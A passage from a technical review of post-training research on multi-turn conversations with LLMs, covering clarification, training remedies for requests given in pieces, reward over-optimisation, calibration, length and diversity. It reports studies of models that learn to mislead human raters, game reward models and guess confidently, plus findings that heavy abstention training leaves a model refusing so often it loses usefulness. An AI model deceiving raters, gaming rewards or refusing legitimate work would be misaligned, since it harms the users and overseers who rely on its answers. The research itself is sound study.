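Tests of other methods suggest that a model can ask well without asking many questions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask simulated users about incomplete software tasks. The reward favoured questions that mattered to the task and that users could answer. The model matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. On a different set of instructions, the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones and made the right choice for 84% of all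 instructions, vague and clear. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed widely in overall accuracy.

Using the reply well remains harder than deciding to ask. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) found that SFT quickly taught models of 7 and 8 billion parameters when to ask, but the quality of their answers afterwards limited their performance. This matches what Chen and colleagues found with database queries. When the answers after a clarification are poor, q stays close to p and asking brings little benefit.

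Developers' guidelines leave the decision to the model's judgement. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, since revised, OpenAI told the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask "as appropriate". An earlier version, whose rules Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, paired clarifying questions with stating assumptions. A third choice, then, is to answer at once and say what the answer assumes. A user who reads "assuming you mean Cambridge in England" can correct the mistake before reading the whole itinerary. If this raises r from 0.5 to 0.8, answering is worth 0.92 when p is 0.6, slightly more than the 0.9 for asking.

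## When a request arrives in pieces: tests and training remedies

Stating an assumption helps only if the chatbot drops it when the user supplies a detail that contradicts it. Chatbots in early 2025 were bad at this. They could solve a problem given in one message but often failed when the same details came one at a time. Researchers have since closed much of this gap in small models, often by training a model to match its own behaviour on complete requests.

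### A problem in five messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, turned ordinary test questions into conversations by splitting them into pieces. One question concerns a boy called Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and asks how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. Split up, the question becomes five messages:

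1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

Three hours looks like the right answer after the fourth message, but the fifth message makes it wrong, so a chatbot that has already answered "three hours" must redo the sum.

The first piece always gives the overall aim, and the assistant isn't told that more details are coming. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. At each turn it picks the piece that best fits the conversation and rewords it to sound natural, so a clarifying question can bring out the right piece early. A program checks each full answer the assistant gives, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out. The assistant can therefore make several attempts, whereas it gets only one when the whole question arrives at once.

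For comparison, the assistant also received each question in a single message, once in the original wording and once as a bulleted list of the pieces. If splitting a question had lost information, the bulleted version would also have been harder than the original.

The test used 600 questions from six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables, and summarising sets of documents. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each question in each format, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. They inspected a sample by hand and judged about 98% of the conversations valid.

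### Separating ability from luck

Ten runs of the same question can give ten different results. Laban and colleagues summarise them with three measures, which they calculate for each question and then average:

- average performance: the mean score, out of 100
- aptitude: the 90th percentile of the scores, which indicates how well the model does in its best runs
- unreliability: the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which is the gap between good and bad runs

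Suppose a model gets ten questions, with ten runs of each. The table shows two ways its average could fall from 90 to 60.

| | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message: solves nine questions every time and one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| In pieces, first case: solves six questions every time and four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| In pieces, second case: solves nine questions in six or seven runs out of ten and one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

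In the first case the model can no longer solve three of the questions. In the second it can still solve all nine, but whether it does depends on chance.

These measures are coarse for the four tasks that are marked right or wrong. A model scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability on a question whether it solves it in three runs out of ten or in seven. A model that becomes somewhat less successful on every question will therefore appear to have become much less reliable while losing little aptitude.

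### How much performance fell

Every model did worse on every task when the question arrived in pieces. The average loss was 39%, a relative figure that would take a score of 90 down to 55. With the same pieces in a single bulleted message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scores for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested, are typical:

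| GPT-4.1, score out of 100 | Original question | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between good and bad runs of the same question averaged about 50 points. Stronger models were also more reliable when questions arrived whole, but not when they arrived in pieces. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the rest.

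In a smaller experiment with two models, the problem appeared even when a question was split into just two parts, and splitting it further made little difference. But conversation alone is not enough to cause it. When the user gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a German document to translate two sentences at a time, they did about as well as when they received it whole. Each new sentence adds to the translation without changing what came before, unlike the detail about melting snowballs, which changes the whole answer.

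The newest models in this test date from April 2025, so its scores do not describe current chatbots. Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran the same benchmark on later models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, and describe the problem as universal (*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2026). Stronger models have since replaced those two models.

### Early guesses and long answers

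Laban and colleagues looked through the conversations for causes and found four habits.

Models answer too soon. In the mathematics and Python tasks, they averaged 30.9 points when they gave their first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they gave it in the last fifth. This is a correlation, and questions that invite an early guess may also be harder.

Models also build on old answers when they should start again. When a request arrived in pieces, final answers were 20% to 300% longer than when the same request came in one message. Even the correct programs were 27% longer, which suggests that they contained leftover code from earlier attempts.

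Details from the middle of a conversation get less attention. In the summary task, the user added documents at each turn. By the eighth summary, 20% of citations were to documents from the latest turn, compared with 8% for those from the second and third turns.

Finally, on five of the six tasks, scores were 10% to 50% higher in the conversations with the shortest replies than in those with the longest. Laban and colleagues suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with the user's requirements. If so, a reward model that favours long replies would make the problem worse.

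Simple repairs help only partly. When the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every message, GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it scored on the original questions. Repeating everything once, at the end, raised the average to 76.6, but in a real conversation nobody knows which message will be the last.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, did not solve the problem either. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 on complete questions but stayed at about 30 on questions given in pieces, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. One different token in an early reply can change the rest of a conversation. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose chat has gone wrong to gather all their requirements into one message and start a new chat.

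### Is RLHF responsible?

The 15 models were finished chatbots that had gone through pretraining and various kinds of post-training. Laban and colleagues did not compare any model before and after RLHF, so their results do not show whether RLHF caused, worsened or reduced the problem. A direct test would run the same conversations on one model after each stage of its training.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPO*, argue that RLVR encourages models to answer incomplete questions because it rewards only correct answers and does not reward a model for saying that information is missing. After they used RLVR to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, the models were more likely to answer incomplete questions directly. But accuracy on problems given in pieces also rose, from 17.0% to 26.1% for the smaller model and from 35.4% to 47.2% for the larger one. Wang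 and colleagues attribute this gain to better mathematical ability.

Li (2025), in *Verifiable Accuracy and Abstention Rewards in Curriculum RL to Alleviate Lost-in-Conversation*, found the same combination in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. After training that rewarded only correct final answers, the model was less likely to decline to answer unanswerable questions, but it kept more of its performance when questions came in pieces. RLVR may therefore encourage guessing, but it did not make the model worse at these conversations overall in either experiment. Neither experiment tested training on human preferences.

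A different explanation is that models stick to what they have already written. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, give an example in which a user asks for the cost of a course of physical therapy. Before it knows the hourly price, the model invents insurance that pays 80%. The user then gives the price, $125 an hour. The 24 hours of therapy cost $3,000, but the model still deducts the invented insurance and answers $600.

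Chen, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify failures on problems that the models could usually solve when given in one message. GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of the failures to earlier replies, which were either wrong or correct but misleading, and the rest to new mistakes in the last reply. The share attributed to earlier replies was also above 70% for the more advanced models o3 and GPT-5-mini. Final answers closely resembled the previous reply, whether it was helpful or harmful. The causes are another model's judgements, so they are suggestive at best.

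In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence because they changed the conversation history and measured the effect. They had the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model regenerate the last reply in its own conversations, once with its earlier replies in the history and once with those replies deleted, keeping the user's messages the same. The table's last column comes from the main evaluation, so comparisons with it are approximate.

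| Accuracy | With its earlier replies | Without them | Complete request in one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 16.8% | 54.5% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics | 60.2% | 78.0% | 89.1% |
| Database queries | 38.2% | 43.2% | 61.2% |
| Python functions | 74.4% | 79.9% | 84.8% |

Deleting the model's earlier replies recovered more than half of the loss on tool calls and mathematics, but only about a fifth on database queries. The gain on Python functions was less certain because the test was small. The earlier replies are therefore one cause of the problem, and on some tasks the main one, which fits the argument about covariate shift. But deletion is not a general remedy, because users often refer to earlier replies, for instance when they ask for a shorter second paragraph.

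Liu and colleagues see the early guess as a reasonable response to training. Developers reward chatbots for being helpful and often penalise evasive replies, and raters may prefer a guess to a question, so the model does what would suit the average user. When the user doesn't object in the next message, the model treats this as agreement. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training alone cannot solve the problem, because the words of the conversation leave the user's intention uncertain.

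That argument works better for early replies than for final ones. By the last turn, the test conversation contains every detail, and models given the same details in one message reached about 95% of their normal performance. Later experiments also closed most of the gap through training alone, at least in small models. The point about silence is still a good one, because the simulated user never objects to invented insurance, though many real users would. The test may therefore exaggerate how often real conversations fail. Laban and colleagues expect that it understates this, since real users may never supply all the details.

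Liu and colleagues leave the chatbot unchanged and add a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one explicit instruction before the chatbot answers. The mediator follows guidelines, such as not treating a user's silence as approval, that another model has drawn from pairs of failed and successful attempts. They report that this recovers much of the lost performance. The rewritten instruction resembles the bulleted message in the original test, except that a model has to work out what to include.

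### Rewards for waiting

One way to prevent premature answers is to reward the model for recognising that it can't answer yet. Li's method, RLAAR, has the model hold whole conversations during training and gives one reward at the end. If the user has supplied every piece of the request, the model earns 1 for a correct answer. If the program has withheld some pieces, the model earns 1 only for stating that it is abstaining.

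Training starts with complete questions, then moves on to questions split into two pieces, then three, up to five. The model advances when its average reward reaches 80% of what it received on complete questions. Without these stages, the model rarely gets a long conversation right at first, so it has few successes to learn from.

Li reports that the method raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 62.6% to 75.1%. The score is the model's accuracy when a request arrives in pieces divided by its accuracy when the same pieces arrive in one message. Averaged over four tasks, accuracy in pieces rose from 50.6% to 60.6%, while one-message accuracy barely changed, from 80.9% to 81.4%. The share of unanswerable questions on which the model withheld an answer rose from 33.5% to 73.4%.

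The second gain is easy to overdo, because a model that always abstains would score 100% on unanswerable questions. Li varied the share of training conversations with withheld pieces, using the 1.7-billion-parameter model:

| Share of conversations with withheld pieces | Performance kept in pieces | Held back on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
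| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Abstaining is easier to learn than solving problems. At a 50% share, the model refused so often that it lost most of its usefulness, so a 10% share gave the best balance.

Illocution-calibrated policy optimisation (ICPO), the method of Wang and colleagues, also rewards restraint but trains on single messages. In philosophy, an illocution is what a speaker does by saying something, such as requesting or promising. A separate model removes one or two facts from a mathematics question to make it unanswerable. The model being trained then earns a reward if it asks one or more questions, discusses the problem, gives answers for different cases or declines to answer. A bare refusal therefore earns as much as a well-chosen question. On complete questions, only a correct answer earns a reward.

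After ICPO, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.4% on mathematics problems given in pieces, compared with 47.2% after ordinary RLVR, and the smaller model scored 32.8% compared with 26.1%. The paper's headline improvement of 75% is relative to the untrained models, while the relative gains over RLVR are 17% and 26%. On competition mathematics problems given in one message, ICPO and RLVR did about equally well, and both did much better than no training. Training that rewards single replies can thus improve whole conversations if it rewards the right kind of reply.

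### Learning from the complete request

The small loss of aptitude suggests that models can still solve these problems. Several methods therefore use a model's answer to the complete request to teach it to answer the same request when it arrives in pieces.

Reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors (RLSTA), from Chen, Zhang and colleagues, starts from recorded conversations. It keeps those in which the model would do better if it received everything in one message, and trains only the last reply. The reward is

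R = C + α · S

Here C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and α is a small weight, one-eighth in these experiments. S is the anchor:

S = [P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(token n)]^(1/n)

Each P is the probability the original model would give that token if it had received the complete request in one message. The root stops long replies from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. If the two tokens in a reply have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, S is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. A sentence about imaginary insurance should score low, because the model would be unlikely to write it after seeing only the user's real requirements.

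The training used school mathematics problems, including some in which the user first gave false numbers and later corrected them. Abstaining gives a model no advantage on those problems, because the first message looks complete. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. For SFT and DPO, the preferred reply was a correct answer to the complete request. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a common algorithm for RLVR that samples several replies and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

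| Accuracy | Mathematics in pieces | Mathematics with corrections | Python in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.8% | 66.9% | 31.2% |
| SFT | 74.0% | 69.4% | 31.0% |
| DPO | 63.3% | 52.2% | 31.2% |
| GRPO | 80.3% | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| RLSTA | 85.7% | 82.2% | 35.0% |

Most of the gain comes from rewarding correct final answers in difficult conversations, which GRPO also does. The anchor adds about five points on math problems given in pieces and nothing on corrections. Its main advantage may be that it can replace the answer checker, since a version trained on the anchor alone did about as well as the full method.

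Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested CollabLLM, which rewards replies for the conversations they lead to. On math problems given in pieces, it scored 43.3%, no better than the untrained model's 44.3%, while RLSTA scored 65.4%. These problems require using every detail correctly, unlike the writing tasks in CollabLLM's human study.

Distillation gives more detailed guidance than a reward because it trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities for every token. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses self-distillation in the second of two training stages. The first stage is SFT on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing details before answering. In the second, the teacher is the original model with all the pieces in one message, and the student gets the same pieces over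 several turns, along with its own earlier replies. This stage trains the student to make its final answer more like the teacher's.

On math problems given in pieces, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 44.7% before training and 55.6% after the first stage, though it then tended to wait too long before answering. Adding self-distillation with prepared earlier replies raised the score to 60.0%, and using the model's own earlier replies instead raised it to 71.7%. This 11.7-point difference is direct evidence for using on-policy data, meaning replies the model generated itself.

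After training, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were 92% to 100% as accurate on requests split across messages as the untrained models were on the same requests in one message. The conversations also used up to a third fewer tokens. Training lowered the smallest model's accuracy on one-message requests by 7.6 points. The others lost at most 4.4 points, which is within the margin of error. With fewer than about 200 further examples for each task, the models also recovered most of their losses on database queries and tool calls.

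MAIGO, from Zheng and colleagues, also corrects the replies in the middle of a conversation. For these replies, the teacher receives only the user's messages so far, without the assistant's earlier replies. It has no more information than the student, so it does not encourage a premature solution, and it has none of the student's mistakes to copy. For the last reply, the teacher also receives the complete request. One training step in five uses only complete requests, to preserve the model's ability to answer them. The method does not need an answer checker.

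Averaged over four tasks, MAIGO raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on requests given in pieces from 52.8% to 66.1%. Accuracy on complete requests fell from 79.3% to 78.6%, and changed by no more than 2.3 points on any one task. Leaving out the training on middle replies lowered accuracy on requests given in pieces by 4.5 points.

### Which remedy works best?

All five methods have been tried on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with school mathematics problems from the same source:

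| Method | Sizes tested, in billions of parameters | In pieces, before | In pieces, after | Single-message ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAAR | 1.7 to 8 | 59.8% | 79.2% | 82.2% before, 83.4% after |
| ICPO | 1.5 and 7 | 35.4% | 55.4% | Competition problems: 27.7% before, 38.2% after |
| RLSTA | 3 to 8 | 63.8% | 85.7% | Relative change of −0.9% to +3.3% across models |
| Found in Conversation | 3 to 14 | 58.9% | 78.7% | 84.2% before, 83.6% after |
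| MAIGO | 3 to 8 | 70.5% | 82.5% | 89.1% before, 90.3% after |

The methods cannot be ranked by their scores after training, because the teams' versions of the test clearly differ in difficulty. The same untrained model scored anywhere from 35.4% to 70.5% on them. Four of the methods gained about 20 points, and MAIGO gained 12 from a higher starting point.

Zheng and colleagues compared several methods under identical conditions, training each for 100 steps. When requests arrived in pieces, average accuracy was 53.0% for SFT, 55.2% for GRPO, 57.6% for RLSTA and 66.1% for MAIGO. This favours MAIGO, but its developers ran the comparison, and RLSTA gained only 6.5 points on mathematics in their tests, compared with nearly 22 in its own paper. An independent team would need to tune each method equally well to settle which works best.

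The choice also depends on how users behave. Rewards for abstaining suit requests that are obviously incomplete, and RLSTA suits users who change their minds. Chen, Wu and Leskovec ran a preliminary test with a simulated user who gave false values and later corrected them. Their 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as it did with a cooperative user.

No method in the table has been tested on a model larger than 14 billion parameters or with human users. Simulated users supplied the details, and nearly all the tasks had answers that a program could check. The trained models mostly kept their ability to handle requests given in a single message, but that was also tested mainly on mathematics, programming and similar tasks. Self-distillation could extend to a request such as drafting a difficult letter, because it needs only the complete request as a guide. In real conversations, though,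 the complete request often doesn't exist at the start, since users may decide what they want only after seeing a draft.

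## Losses in accuracy, calibration and variety

When no program can check a reply, developers have to train on a reward model's score, which is sometimes wrong. Training reinforces a bad reply with a high score as much as a good reply with the same score, so the policy learns to produce both. Over-optimisation means training past the point where higher scores mean better replies. It helps to explain several known problems with RLHF, including false confidence and padded answers. Researchers have measured nearly all of these problems in single replies, so their size in long conversations is mostly unknown.

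### When a higher score stops meaning a better reply

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, from the InstructGPT project, had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimised replies against a smaller model's score while tracking the gold score.

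At first both scores rose. Then the small model's score went on rising while the gold score levelled off and fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β·ln d)

Best-of-n draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The constant α reflects how much real quality the small model's score captures, and β reflects how quickly its errors outweigh the gains. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 replies. By d = 4 all the improvement is gone.

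The reward model's scores contain two kinds of error. The first is random noise. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, and both follow a bell curve, a reply that scores 2 points above average can be expected to be only 1 point better. Such noise makes progress slower than it looks but never reverses it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall in true quality to the second kind, which occurs on replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length long after extra words stop helping.

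The KL penalty did little about this. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Stopping early helps only if the team knows when the gold score peaks, and the learned score doesn't show this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

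Larger reward models and those trained on more data led to higher gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Collecting fresh comparisons should also help. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts a gain of β·d·ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, which the team did not test. A larger policy gained less from training but did not over-optimise more.

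These experiments used GPT-3 models, but later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes, and says it can begin before the first pass through the data is complete. The learned errors can be very simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies.

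*PIRA* (2025) lists two common remedies besides limiting how far the policy moves: combining the scores of several reward models, and averaging the weights of several reward models into one. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the problem as a form of covariate shift, since the reward model learned from the replies of an older policy. Its method repeatedly corrects the reward model for the current policy's replies, without new human labels. Training with this method reached a higher reward than standard PPO, which stalled.

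A tester can detect over-optimisation by saving copies of the policy during training and having people compare the copies' replies. A model can also judge the replies if it played no part in the training. The curves above all come from single replies, but a score for a whole conversation can have errors too. Jiang and colleagues had this problem when they rewarded only the end of a negotiation or game, so they had to add checks on every reply.

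### False confidence

A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions and compared the probability it assigned to each option with how often that option was correct. The average difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the comparison does not separate the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of its post-training.

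A later experiment comes closer to doing so. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They measured the model's confidence as the share of answers in the largest group, so if 35 of 50 answers are some version of "Paris", the confidence is 70%. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

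Preference training can harm calibration because it lacks a correction that training on text prediction provides. A base model that is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time could predict text better by lowering its confidence, so training on prediction pushes it to do so. In preference training with a weak KL penalty, even a modest preference for one answer can lead the policy to give it almost every time, however uncertain the answer is.

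Not all models are overconfident after post-training. In more than 650 tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, nearly all base models that answered immediately were well calibrated, whatever their size. Many post-trained models were overconfident, but some were underconfident on school mathematics when they reasoned step by step. Base models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident. Their most common answer to a question was usually right, but many of the 50 attempts gave a different answer.

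Users see only how certain the wording sounds, not these probabilities. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour confident wording. They added a confidence score to two copies of the same reply, between 0 and 3 on one and between 7 and 10 on the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even for replies that had lost the original comparison. A policy trained on these rewards can increase its reward by adding a high confidence score to every reply.

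Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

reward = r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the reply without its stated confidence, a is a running average of recent scores, and s is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply that scores 1 above average gains 0.8 if its confidence is 0.9. A reply that scores 1 below average loses 0.8 at the same confidence and gains 0.8 if its confidence is 0.1. The formula relies on an above-average score as a sign that the answer is right, so any mistakes in the reward model carry over into this adjustment.

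The table shows results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| | Llama 3 8B, calibration error | Llama 3 8B, accuracy | Mistral 7B, calibration error | Mistral 7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.208 | 71.8% | 0.163 | 77.4% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 76.4% | 0.177 | 77.5% |
| PPO, retrained reward model | 0.121 | 77.1% | 0.116 | 76.3% |
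| PPO, adjusted score | 0.046 | 77.0% | 0.131 | 75.9% |

Both remedies cut the error with little or no loss of accuracy. The evidence that ordinary PPO made calibration worse is weaker than Leng and colleagues suggest. When the models answered without reasoning first, PPO lowered Llama's calibration error on four of six datasets and raised Mistral's slightly on five. Stated confidence rose after RLHF, but accuracy often did too, which can shrink the gap between them.

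All of these tests used single questions. In a conversation, a tester could ask for an answer and a confidence level after every message, then compare confidence with accuracy at each turn. A chatbot that reports 90% confidence in its answer after the second of the five snowball messages is badly calibrated, even if its last answer is right. The nearest multi-turn evidence comes from RLVR, where the models that Wang and colleagues trained became more likely to answer incomplete questions directly.

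### Guessing in current models

Guessing is still common in the leading models of late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, on which a model may decline to answer. The firm, which tests AI models independently, defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

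The rate therefore covers only questions the model did not get right. In "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index" (November 2026), the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1", from late October, it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

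A model can have a high hallucination rate and still know a great deal. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best accuracy on the benchmark, at 79%, and the best net score, at 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had a hallucination rate of only 8%. A user who wants to know how often an answer will be wrong needs the accuracy as well as the hallucination rate.

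These figures do not show that RLHF causes guessing, because they come from finished products that differ in size, data and every stage of training. Artificial Analysis did not test any of them before and after RLHF. The effort setting also affects the rate, which for Gemini 4 Carbon was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Other parts of training can also encourage guessing. Ordinary RLVR gives no credit for admitting ignorance, and neither do most benchmarks, so even a guess with a 5% chance of success is worth making. The benchmark behind these figures asks isolated questions, so it does not measure whether models guess more or less as a chat goes on.

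### Wrong answers that convince people

Human raters have limited time, so RLHF might teach a model to look right instead of being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, which raters had three minutes to judge. In the other, the model wrote a program, and experienced student programmers had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

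For the passages, Wen and colleagues trained the model once with a reward model for that task and once with a general one based on people's votes between chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three cases, but raters accepted far more of the model's work. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

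| | Rise in share of answers that raters accepted | Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters put in no less effort with the trained model. They took slightly longer over its programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. On the passages, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote.

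Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report major bugs in the code. It cut the passages so short that in about 87% of the examples the model lacked the information to find the right answer. The model could not learn to be right more often, so it could raise its score only by becoming more persuasive. When they fixed the bugs and used a newer Llama model, RLHF greatly improved accuracy instead.

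Chandna and colleagues reran only the passage task with the general reward, so the other two results have not had the same check. The programming result also depends on an unusual reward for passing two easy tests, a much cruder standard than a model of human preferences. Wen and colleagues defend this reward because it agreed with raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Together, the two studies make it plausible that a policy will learn to persuade when it can't learn the task, but they don't show that standard RLHF usually has this effect.

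The original design is still a good way to test for the problem. It requires questions with known answers, raters who cannot see those answers, and a count of the wrong replies the raters accept before and after training. An ordinary preference test would miss the problem because higher approval would look like success. Both studies used single outputs. In a conversation, a user could ask follow-up questions that expose a weak argument, but the chatbot would also have more chances to defend it.

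### Length

Raters often prefer longer answers, sometimes for good reason, and a reward model can learn to reward length instead of quality. Using three sets of preference data, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the rise in reward during RLHF came from longer replies. Training with a reward for length alone produced most of ordinary RLHF's advantage over SFT. They traced the problem mainly to the reward models. In one case, according to Wen and colleagues' summary, a reward model based on votes from a question-and-answer website led to long replies of lower quality.

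A developer can subtract a length penalty from the reward, or balance the training data so that the longer reply does not usually win. Neither method prevents over-optimisation in general. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model, but quality still declined, and the decline may have got worse. Smaller models, and models that training kept closer to their starting point, relied more on length.

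A tester can check for this bias by comparing replies of similar length, or by estimating what the win rate would be if lengths were equal. AlpacaEval, the set of instructions on which Kirk and colleagues tested RLHF, has included a length-adjusted win rate since 2024. Adjusting the win rate does not stop a model from learning to pad its replies.

Singhal and colleagues measured single replies. Length is probably a bigger problem in a conversation, because the user has to read every reply and the model receives them all again as input. Laban and colleagues found lower scores in conversations with longer replies, though this was only a correlation. CollabLLM's reward addresses the problem more directly by penalizing the total amount of text in a conversation.

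### Similar replies

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's summaries of the same post much more alike. A weak KL penalty explains part of this. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed a further cause in 2025, which they call typicality bias. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may prefer the more predictable of two equally good replies. The score that the reward model learns is then roughly

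r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + α · ln π_ref(y|x)

The last term is higher for replies that the starting model was already likely to write, and α sets the strength of the bias. With this score, the ideal policy under the standard objective is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality(x, y)/β)

If α is zero, replies of equal quality keep their original proportions. If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, and the more common of these replies become even more common. Suppose a model has two equally good jokes about coffee and starts out telling one 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the more common joke's share rises to 92%.

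Zhang, Yu and colleagues looked for the bias in human ratings of equally correct replies. Raters favoured the replies to which base models assigned higher probability, with estimates of α between about 0.57 and 0.65. They suggest a remedy that needs no training, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary requests did. The model can therefore still produce the rarer jokes after preference training.

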